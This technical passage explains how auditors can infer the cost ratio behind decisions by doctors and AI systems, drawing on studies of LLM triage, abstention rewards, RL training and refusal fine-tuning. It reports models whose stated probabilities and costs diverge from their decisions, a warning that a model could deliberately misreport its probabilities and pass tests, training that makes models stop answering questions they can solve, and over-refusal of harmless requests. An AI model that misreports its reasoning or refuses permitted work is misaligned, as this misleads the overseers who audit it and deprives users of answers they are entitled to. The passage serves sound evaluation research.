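Suppose a doctor's threshold is 9% and an auditor wants to find it to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the patients' risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, D is 1 and 185 decisions are enough. If only one patient in 500 has a risk within 2 points above the threshold, and one in 500 within 2 points below, D is 0.1 and the auditor needs 1,845 decisions. Even with the threshold known to within 2 points, r could be anywhere from 8.1 to 13.3. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

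An auditor who can choose the cases should therefore choose uncertain ones. This selection would bias error counts but doesn't bias the estimate of the ratio, because the calculation uses each case's probability rather than the share of positives in the sample.

### Deciders who ignore evidence

A decision-maker may switch from one action to the other at the wrong cases because she overlooks evidence. Suppose an emergency doctor has no time to read a heart tracing that raises a patient's risk from 5% to 60%, and she sends him home. If we use all the evidence to estimate her threshold, it seems to be above 60%, which would make r less than 0.67. But the evidence she used put the risk at 5%, so her decision is consistent with a threshold of 9%.

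If the auditor knows which evidence the doctor uses, he can follow Laidlaw and Russell in calculating each patient's probability from that evidence alone, then look for the switching point as before. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, except that D is now the density of these new probabilities. The result requires that raising the cost of false positives never changes any of her decisions from no to yes, which holds for someone who makes the best use of a fixed set of facts.

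If the auditor doesn't know which facts the decider uses, the auditor has to infer both the facts and the threshold from the decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is still possible under an extra technical condition, but that the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Halving the margin of error, ε, then takes about four times as many decisions. If the auditor knows only that a decider's total cost is close to the minimum, different ratios can explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data.

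An analyst can also apply the method to different groups separately. If a doctor's threshold is 9% for insured patients and 20% for uninsured ones, she treats a missed heart attack as 10 times as bad as needless treatment in the first group and only 4 times as bad in the second. Comparing the two groups' error rates might not reveal this difference, because those rates also depend on how many borderline patients each group contains.

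### Fitting inconsistent decisions

Counting matches gave two separate ranges for the ten patients. Economists usually handle such inconsistency with a discrete-choice model, which assumes that a decider mostly picks the cheaper option but makes more mistakes when the options are close. In the logit version of the model, the log-odds of sending a patient to hospital equal the expected cost of keeping her at home minus the expected cost of sending her. If correct decisions cost nothing, this gives

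log-odds of acting = p·C_FN − (1 − p)·C_FP = −C_FP + (C_FP + C_FN)·p

This is an ordinary logistic regression of the decisions on the probabilities. If it has intercept a and slope b, then

t = −a/b and r = −(a + b)/a

For the ten patients, the best fit has an intercept of −5.02 and a slope of 36.0. C_FP is therefore 5.02 and C_FN is 31.0, which gives a threshold of 13.9% and a ratio r of 6.2. This threshold matches only eight decisions, one fewer than the best thresholds found by counting, because the fit also depends on how far each patient is from the switching point. With only ten cases, a rough 95% interval for the threshold runs from 7% to 21%, which corresponds to an r between about 4 and 13.

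Only the ratio of the fitted costs, 5.02 and 31.0, can be recovered, because doubling both costs and the random part of the decisions would not change how often the decider makes each choice. If the decisions never conflict, there is no noise to serve as a unit, and the fitted costs grow without limit. The auditor should then report the gap between the highest probability left alone and the lowest one acted on.

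The logit model also assumes that a change of one percentage point matters equally at every probability. For a decider that works in odds, the step from 1% to 2% is far larger than the step from 50% to 51%. The difference matters most for systems with high ratios, because they switch decisions at very low probabilities.

### A third choice adds a second ratio

Many systems can also defer, for example by asking for another test. If deferring always costs C_D, the best choice depends on the probability and two ratios, d = C_D/C_FP and the usual r. The system should leave a case alone when the probability is below d/r, act when it is above 1 − d, and defer in between.

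With r = 10 and d = 0.5, the system switches from leaving cases alone to deferring at 5%, and from deferring to acting at 50%. An auditor who ignores the deferrals would calculate a ratio of 19 from the first point alone or 1 from the second. The correct calculation uses both points. The upper one gives d = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the lower one then gives r = 0.5/0.05 = 10. If d is above r/(1 + r), deferring never has the lowest expected cost, so there is only one threshold. If d is very small, the system defers almost every time and leaves too few yes-or-no decisions to estimate r.

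### Does a language model use the probability it states?

The probability a language model states when asked may have little to do with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* and applied them to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease or diabetes, whether children had a fever and whether crying infants had colic. For each task, the researchers used 200 cases and asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

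The main test checks whether the stated probability contains all the model's information that is relevant to the decision. If it does, adding the decision to the probability should not improve a statistical prediction of whether the patient is ill. Adding it improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and task. On average, it reduced the squared error by about 5% or 6% for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. For example, Llama may state 10% for two patients but diagnose only the one who is ill. A fit to its stated probabilities would treat that difference in decisions as noise.

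Another test is whether a model's choices move in the right direction as its stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. Results for the other six were consistent with choices that sometimes didn't move at all. Yamin and colleagues also told the models how they would score the probability, then asked for it again. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the same question was repeated, while Llama's changed considerably more.

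The last test uses only the probabilities. A model's estimate of a patient's risk should equal the average of the estimates it would give after learning one more fact, weighted by the probability of each possible value of that fact. The models generally violated this rule more than a simple statistical baseline did, including models that did well on the tests involving decisions. A model's probabilities can therefore guide its decisions even when they are inconsistent with each other.

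A model that passes the tests behaves as if it holds its stated belief. Yamin and colleagues caution that passing doesn't prove it holds that belief, since a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its probabilities and still pass.

### Ratios that models state and ratios that fit their decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) used the same four tasks and four model configurations to estimate cost ratios. Each decision was to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, so each fit gave two ratios. The paper then checked how often a model's decision was the lowest-cost option under a given set of costs. The first column of the table uses the costs given in the model's own output, and the other columns use costs fitted to its decisions.

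| Model | Costs the model named | Fitted, plain question | Fitted, model's own probability in the prompt | Fitted, true probability in the prompt | Fitted, costs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 90% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 91% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 99% | 74% |

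All four stated a higher ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost than their decisions implied. Asking about the costs for a specific patient didn't reliably improve their answers. An auditor should therefore not accept a model's stated cost ratio as an estimate of the encoded one.

Yamin and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to describe the costs behind the decisions. However, they asked what the relative costs should be, not which costs the model was using. A model could answer that question sincerely and still decide differently, as the Philadelphia probation department did when it declared a ratio of 10. Part of the gap also arises because the fitted costs were chosen to match the decisions and the named costs were not.

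High consistency can also occur when the decisions contain almost no information about r. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was 99% consistent with its fitted costs on diabetes and 0% consistent with the costs it had stated. Under the plain question, models deferred almost every time on some tasks, and a rule that always defers can explain such decisions nearly perfectly. Auditors should therefore compare the consistency score with the share of the most common decision.

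Putting a probability in the prompt made the models defer less, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate and so added no information. The fitted cost of deferring therefore rose. An auditor who adds a risk score to the prompt is measuring a different decision rule from the one the model follows without it.

Stating the costs usually moved the fitted ratios in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. The ratio for GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target more often than the others, and moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. DeepSeek-R1's ratio moved the wrong way most often. Yamin and colleagues also calculated how much each model's total cost would fall if it adopted the stated costs and kept its own probabilities. These predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model had actually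 adopted, so the fitted costs help to predict the effect of changing the prompt.

The same exercise worked badly for probabilities. Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model's costs would stay the same and predicted how much it would gain from being given the true probability. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26, but it was 0.75 when they allowed for the change in the fitted costs.

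When the researchers added random errors averaging about 10% to the probabilities, the typical ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five answers to the same question changed it by less than 2%. Random errors largely cancel out over many cases, but a constant bias, such as stating every patient's odds twice as high as they are, would shift the ratio by the same factor.

### Emergency triage with 18 model configurations

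In July 2026, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues used the same method in a larger study, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. It covered two models each from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash), with three levels of reasoning for each model. The 1,248 cases came from 39 medical scenarios written by doctors. Each scenario had a version with test results and one without, and each version had 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex.

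For every case, Yamin and colleagues used separate prompts to get the model's probability that the patient needed emergency care and its yes-or-no decision on whether to go to the emergency department. They then used the logit model to fit a single cost ratio to each configuration. A rule based on that ratio and the model's probabilities generally reproduced 80% to 100% of the decisions.

With no costs in the prompt, the fitted ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies. They differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A clinic that turns up the reasoning level to get better diagnoses may therefore also change the threshold for sending patients to hospital.

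The researchers next told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to a needless visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed these instructions closely at every reasoning level. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so only with reasoning on. Without it, their thresholds stayed within a narrow range whatever the ratio. Both Claude models shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios. Giving the models the threshold itself, such as 9% instead of a ratio of 10:1, had similar effects.

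The method is also weakest at extreme ratios. A ratio of 100 puts the threshold at 1%, and the fit can only locate it precisely if the model gives enough cases a probability close to 1%. Some of the weaker models used a narrow range of probabilities, which makes very high and very low ratios hard to recover even if the model follows the instruction.

The wording of the probability question can also distort the estimate. Whether someone is having a heart attack is a fact, but whether she "needs" emergency care depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a model treats anyone with a 10% chance of a heart attack as needing emergency care. It may then give a 90% probability that such a patient needs it, and decide to send her. Fitting its decisions to its answers could give a ratio near 1, although its 10% threshold for heart attack risk implies a ratio of 9. The earlier study mostly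 avoided this problem by asking about named conditions, and an auditor should do the same wherever possible.

Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so the fitted ratios describe how the models act on their own estimates and may differ from the ratios the models encode. For hospitals that know what ratio they want, Yamin and colleagues suggest having doctors review a sample of local cases, then choosing the cutoff on the model's stated probabilities that gives the lowest total error cost in that sample. This corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, but only if emergencies are as common in the sample as among the hospital's patients.

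### The ratio behind ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies

All the cases in the triage study came from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked the service to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In the main test, it recommended the emergency department in only 31 of 64 emergencies and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 33.

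Yamin and colleagues argue that much of this failure reflects an unstated preference for avoiding needless visits. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, which ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. When the prompt made a missed emergency 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%.

That increase came without any more needless visits, although lowering the threshold alone would normally add some. The study reports that ChatGPT Health lay below the ROC curve for GPT-5-mini's probabilities, so a simple cutoff on those probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-positive rate. No cost ratio makes such an operating point the best available, so part of the failure must have another cause. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have followed one consistent trade-off.

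They also stress that they could not audit the service itself. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not published its system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration. GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with the published ones more than any other model's did. This supports using it as a substitute, but it cannot show how the unpublished instructions affected the service's decisions.

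The format of the original test may also have affected the result. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test forced the service to choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. The four options also make the ratio harder to interpret. Seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours is closer to deferring than to staying at home, so a study that counts it as a "no" merges two choices with different costs.

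Despite these doubts, we can apply the bounds from error counts to the published rates. The triage study reports two pairs of rates. In the main analysis of 576 cases, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies, with a false-positive rate of about 10%. An analysis of all 1,248 cases reports 42% and 8%, and its chart caption attributes these rates to GPT-5-mini.

The second pair almost certainly also describes ChatGPT Health. The supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* show that the service sent 31 of the 64 main emergencies to the emergency department, and all 128 textbook ones, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. It also sent about 103 of the 384 patients for whom doctors accepted either emergency care or a visit within 24 to 48 hours. That is about 262 of 640 cases, or 41%. It made about 50 false positives, or 8% of 608.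 The tables omit the urgency levels for 160 other cases about suicidal thoughts, which could account for the missing percentage point.

The next table gives the bounds for both pairs. Its middle row is a third calculation from the same counts, with the textbook emergencies added to the main analysis.

| What counts as an emergency | Emergencies and other cases | Caught | False-positive rate | Range for r |
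|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors agreed on emergency care, textbook cases left out | 64 and 512 | 48% | 10% | 1.7 to 14 |
| Doctors agreed on emergency care, textbook cases included | 192 and 512 | 83% | 10% | 0.3 to 14 |
| Doctors considered emergency care necessary or acceptable | 640 and 608 | 42% | 8% | 0.2 to 1.5 |

The first and last ranges don't overlap, although they describe the same service. The first implies that the service treated a missed emergency as at least 1.7 times as bad as a needless visit, while the last implies at most 1.5 times as bad, and perhaps much less bad.

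Most of the difference comes from the mix of cases. The first analysis had 8 other cases for each emergency and the last had 0.95, while the error rates hardly changed. Both bounds are proportional to the number of other cases per emergency, so the change in mix alone lowers them by a factor of more than eight. The researchers' choice of scenarios determined both mixes, and neither shows how often real users have emergencies. If 2% of users did and the error rates stayed at 48% and 10%, r would lie between 10 and 85.

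The definition of an emergency also changes what r measures. In the last row, about nine in ten of the missed emergencies involve patients for whom doctors thought a visit within 24 to 48 hours could be acceptable. Failing to send one of them to hospital is much less serious than missing a stroke. A ratio below 1.5 would be alarming for strokes but could be reasonable for these patients.

Yamin and colleagues describe the service as strongly prioritising resources over safety. This is fair relative to the other models, which caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies in the main analysis with false-positive rates of 12% to 28%. But the bounds from the same analysis rule out an r below 1 if we accept its mix of cases. The bounds also can't show that the other models had higher ratios, because those models' error rates are compatible with any ratio from 2.4 to 96, which overlaps with the range for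 ChatGPT Health.

The 64 emergencies in the main analysis are also versions of just two scenarios, an asthma attack and ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). ChatGPT Health caught 4 of the 32 asthma cases and 27 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases. It may have underestimated the probability that this particular asthma attack was an emergency, or given it a high probability and still advised waiting. Only the first explanation would leave r unaffected. An auditor would need the service's own probabilities for the asthma cases to tell which is right, but the version that made those decisions is no longer available.

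## Finding the ratio in rewards, penalties and constraints

Reinforcement learning scores a system on the results of its actions and adjusts it to score higher. The developer has to put a number on each result, so an auditor who can see the rewards can calculate the cost ratio they favour:

r = (reward for acting − reward for holding back, in a positive case) / (reward for holding back − reward for acting, in a negative case)

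The trained system encodes this ratio only if training achieved what the rewards favour. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that it often doesn't.

### Rewards for answering and abstaining

Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one and gets 0 for saying that it doesn't know. Here answering is the action, and a positive case is a question the model would get right. A wrong answer is a false positive, and abstaining on a question the model would have got right is a false negative. With a chance p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

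p > k/(1 + k)

so t = k/(1 + k) and r = 1/k.

| Penalty k | Answer if the chance of being right is above | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no upper limit |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.11 |

An auditor who treats abstaining as the action will get k instead of 1/k, so it is worth stating which convention applies.

If abstaining earns a points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + k)/(1 + k). A reward of 0.75 for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, gives the same threshold as a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports 2026 experiments in which moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

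The reward for abstaining can also vary by question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), it is one minus an estimate of the model's chance of being right, with some adjustments. If we ignore the adjustments and suppose that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, abstaining earns 0.9 on a question that the model has a 10% chance of getting right, and 0.1 on one with a 90% chance. The threshold is 50%, not either of these rewards, because answering has the higher expected reward when p, the chance of being right, is above 1 − p.

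Most tests of language models set k to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, and found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used it. A model with a 1% chance of being right should guess. They argue that this helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence, since developers choose and tune models by these scores. Their proposal is to state a threshold t in each question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

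In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers were right, so the encoded ratio was above the intended 0.11.

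Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 models responded even less to stated penalties. With penalties of up to 100, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. Some newer models follow stated costs much better, as GPT-5.4 did in the emergency triage study.

### Training with graded penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, using a different penalty for each copy.

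| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed 1 right answer and about 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, or 0.2 right answers lost for each error avoided. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about 7 right answers for each error avoided. Each figure lies between the old and new penalties, as expected if the models switch when the rewards favour switching. The comparison is rough because each row comes from a separate training run.

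Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but it responded only weakly to the penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar attempt, in which the rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the stated threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, got the same result and traced it to the training algorithm.

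The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), generates several responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight contains two wrong answers and six abstentions. The wrong answers then score −1.73 and the abstentions 0.58, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty can affect training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

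This explains the failure in the repeated experiment but may not explain the original one, because the 2025 paper lists a different algorithm, PPO, as its default and lists GRPO for only one other variant.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, which would otherwise have dominated training. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on more questions, from about 19% to about 49% averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%. A 90% target should give r = 0.11, but with 81% accuracy the lower bound from error counts is 19/81, or 0.23.

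A larger model came closer to the target, falling short by an average of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy over all questions together. But on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, its average shortfall was 37 points. The same target can therefore encode very different ratios in different subjects.

### Penalties that training erases

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what GRPO does once answers become rare. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's score after the division depends only on whether it was right. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, the rewards imply a threshold of 82% and r = 0.22, but the training signal implies r = 1.

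Penalties can also produce a model that never answers. If answering everything would lose points on average, training can make answers rarer even for questions the model would get right. Developers usually add a term that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Che and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that this term's effect weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement. In their experiments, within ten training steps, language models stopped answering questions they could still solve.

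The logic-puzzle experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues had similar results. At a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on everything. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. An auditor would have measured a very different ratio at step 80 than at step 300.

Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, with a reward for accurate confidence. The developer then applies a cutoff to the reported confidence when the model is in use.

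### Abstaining more is not following the threshold

When adding a scoring rule to a prompt makes a model abstain more, the model may be responding to the wording rather than to the costs. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two effects in 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering four model families at three stages of training. The prompts offered t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On 500 short factual questions, Moon varied t and, separately, included or omitted the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

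At a threshold of 75%, adding that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

Moon also checked whether answers to individual questions were consistent across thresholds. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a higher one. One version was inconsistent in this way on 40% of questions, although the average was 13.5%.

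A model might not follow the threshold because it doesn't know how accurate it is. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The effective threshold is the stated probability at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The table shows the results for the released version of OLMo 3 7B, with its abstention rates from the main experiment.

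| Stated threshold | Stated r | Effective threshold | Effective r | Abstention without the line | Abstention with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 55% | 0.82 | 80% | 97% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 64% | 0.56 | 70% | 97% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 68% | 0.47 | 68% | 98% |

The stated ratio fell by a factof of nine, while the effective ratio fell by a factor of 1.7. OLMo 3 was one of the more responsive families. The released Tulu 3 model's effective threshold fell from 11% to 5% as the stated threshold rose, though both values are below the lowest probability Moon tested. In most of the models, the chance of giving the answer rose only gradually with the stated probability, so the effective threshold is the middle of a broad range of probabilities.

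An abstention rate that looks suitably cautious for a 90% threshold can be wrong for a 50% one. At the 50% threshold, models given the "I abstain" line answered only 7% of the questions. Applying a cutoff outside the model, to its recalibrated estimate that its answer was true, produced answers to 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those were right. This external cutoff had the advantage of being calibrated on the same questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it sometimes did worse than never answering.

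Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3 on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should, but it was still sensitive to the added sentence. An auditor should therefore vary the stated costs and the wording one at a time.

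### How discounting enlarges a penalty

Many policies make a series of decisions, and an error can end the series. The written penalty then leaves out the reward the system would have earned later.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for each step it works. A crash costs 100 points and ends the episode. Pausing for one step earns nothing but prevents a crash if one is about to happen. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with the present one. After a crash, the robot loses

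γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

in addition to the 100 points. A needless pause costs 1 point, so r equals the total.

| γ | Future reward lost | r | Pause if the risk of a crash is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 109 | 0.91% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 199 | 0.50% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1,099 | 0.09% |

Developers often choose γ to make training stable. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 in this example makes the robot more than five times as cautious, even though the crash penalty stays at 100.

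The result also depends on the risk in later steps, which the table sets to zero. If each later step had a 0.1% chance of a crash that pausing couldn't prevent, r at γ = 0.999 would be about 549. At a 1% chance, the expected return from later steps would be slightly negative, and r would be about 99.

Ending the episode can even turn the crash penalty into a net gain. Some developers deduct 1 point per step to make a system finish quickly, so a crash that ends the episode avoids γ/(1 − γ) points of discounted future deductions. With a crash penalty of 100 points, the robot loses 1 point by crashing at γ = 0.99 but gains 899 points at γ = 0.999.

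### Limits instead of prices

A developer may prefer to set a limit on harm and let training find the price. The usual method is to maximise

reward − λ × (harm − limit)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. At the best policy, λ is the extra reward the system could earn if the developer allowed one more unit of harm. If the system stays under the limit without any pressure, λ is zero. This doesn't mean that the developer considers harm free.

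If training minimises false positives subject to a cap on the share of positive cases missed, the cap works like the detection targets discussed earlier, and the multiplier on the cap is the cost ratio. This ratio depends on the cap and on how good the system is, as the simulated classifier with 1% positive cases shows.

| Cap on missed positive cases | λ for the original model | λ for the better model |
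|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72 | 14 |
| 10% | 174 | 51 |
| 5% | 360 | 153 |

Halving the cap from 10% to 5% doubles the relative weight of a miss for the original model and triples it for the better one. Someone who reports only "a 10% limit" has therefore not specified a ratio.

An early example for chatbots is Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023. It uses one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, and adjusts λ during training to keep average harm under a limit. The final λ is not yet r, because the two scores have arbitrary units. Doubling every harm score and the limit halves λ without changing the best policy.

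To convert λ into the ratio r, an auditor needs typical harm and helpfulness scores for both errors. Suppose λ is 2, complying with a harmful request adds 5 points of harm and 3 of helpfulness, and refusing a harmless request loses 4 points of helpfulness. Then r = (2 × 5 − 3)/4 = 1.75.

He and colleagues also state their goal as a limit, that at least a share p of the model's answers should be right, but they train with rewards that favour answering only when the chance of being right exceeds p. The second rule is stricter. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 20. If p is 90%, the reward favours answering only the 80. A model that answers all 100 would be right 91% of the time and meet the limit, but answering the other 20 is worthwhile only if r is at least 0.67. An auditor who knows only that a system meets its accuracy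 target therefore can't assume that the system uses that target as its threshold for answering.

### Why many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a system's rewards from its behaviour, but behaviour alone doesn't determine them. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, as in discrete-choice fitting. Fixing the scale still leaves other ambiguities.

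The robot with γ = 0.99 pauses when the risk of a crash is above 0.5%. An observer can infer from this that r = 199, but not how the total divides between the penalty and the lost future reward. A penalty of 190 with γ = 0.9 gives the same policy. With γ = 0.999, staying in operation is worth 999, so a bonus of 800 for crashing also gives the same policy.

Two sets of rewards can also differ at every step and still favour the same decisions. This happens if each state has a potential Φ and one set adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the other's reward for each move. For the robot with γ = 0.99, suppose Φ is 50 while it operates and 0 after a crash. Working now earns 0.5 per step, pausing earns −0.5 and a crash earns −150. The robot still gives up 1 point by pausing instead of working and 199 by crashing instead of pausing. Dividing the written penalty by the written reward for a step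 gives 300 for this version and 100 for the original, but the correct ratio for both is 199.

The cost ratio is thus easier to recover than the rewards, but it may not carry over to a new setting. If every later step has a 1% chance of an unavoidable crash, the robot with a penalty of 100 and γ = 0.99 has a ratio of about 99. The robot with a penalty of 190 and γ = 0.9 behaved identically before, but its ratio is now about 182. Predicting what a policy would do after retraining in a new environment requires the rewards and the discount factor, or observations from several environments.

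### Preference training and inherited cutoffs

Developers often train models on comparisons, in which a person or program picks the better of two outputs. This training can change what a model's probabilities mean. Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested this effect in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), using a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. A small language model read a description of each push and gave probabilities for 12 possible outcomes, nine of them hazardous. The system blocked the push if the total probability of the hazardous outcomes was above a cutoff.

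The action here is blocking. In the main test, the cost of a hazard was three times the value of a successful push, so r = 3. The best cutoff on held-out examples was 0.23, close to the 0.25 the formula gives.

The researchers then continued training with a judge that always told the truth. For each push, the judge saw two descriptions and chose the one closer to what had happened. The Bradley–Terry method, a standard way to learn from comparisons, raised the model's probability for the winner relative to the loser. But a description can win by resembling the real outcome, even if what it describes never happens. In the main test, training moved about 40 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred for that push. More comparisons did not help, because the distortion is present even at the method's optimum.

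Some of the added probability fell on hazards, so the model overstated the danger. With the old cutoff of 0.23, the share of pushes blocked needlessly rose from 1.7% to about 13%, and the share wrongly allowed fell from 3.7% to zero. Choosing the cutoff again on held-out examples gave 0.42 in one run and 0.46 in another, and removed the loss.

If training multiplied the odds of a hazard by the same factor for every push, the change in the best cutoff implies a factor of 2.4 to 2.9. As a rough estimate, the old cutoff then encodes a ratio of 7 to 9 instead of 3. Putting the new cutoffs into r = (1 − τ)/τ would give ratios of 1.2 to 1.4, although these cutoffs are the best ones for a ratio of 3.

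Shi and colleagues also trained the model on the same comparisons with a method that accounted for the judge's rule, and the model's probabilities stayed accurate. When they removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list, the average loss from keeping the old cutoff became too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The evidence comes from one small model and one simulated task. The Bradley–Terry loss is a special case of direct preference optimization, a common way to train chatbots, but Shi and colleagues did not test the usual form, which also compares the model with a reference copy. An auditor who finds a cutoff that predates preference training should check how often cases just above and below it turn out to be positive.

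## How safety-training data sets the balance between refusing and complying

Most chatbots get their tendency to refuse from fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. They have no refusal cutoff for an auditor to read. Refusing is the action here, so a false negative is a harmful request that the model answers and a false positive is a harmless request that it refuses.

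### Refusal examples as a rough class prior

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each example's response given its request. Suppose 100 training requests contain the word "kill", with 30 harmful ones paired with refusals and 70 harmless ones, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, paired with answers. A model that relied only on that word would learn to refuse such requests 30% of the time. Doubling the refusal examples would raise this to 60/130, or 46%, much as changing the class proportions in training data shifts a classifier's output.

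Weighting the examples has a similar effect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Llama 3 model trained with all the weight on refusals refused 100% of a set of harmless requests that resembled its harmful training examples. With a fifth of the weight on refusals, it refused 71%.

The prior-shift formula for classifiers still can't turn these proportions into a cost ratio. One obstacle is that the cutoff for refusing depends on how responses are worded. Refusals tend to start the same way, while answers start in many different ways. If "I'm sorry" has a probability of 30% and no other opening has more than 10%, a chatbot that always picks the most likely next word will refuse, even if the other 70% is all answers.

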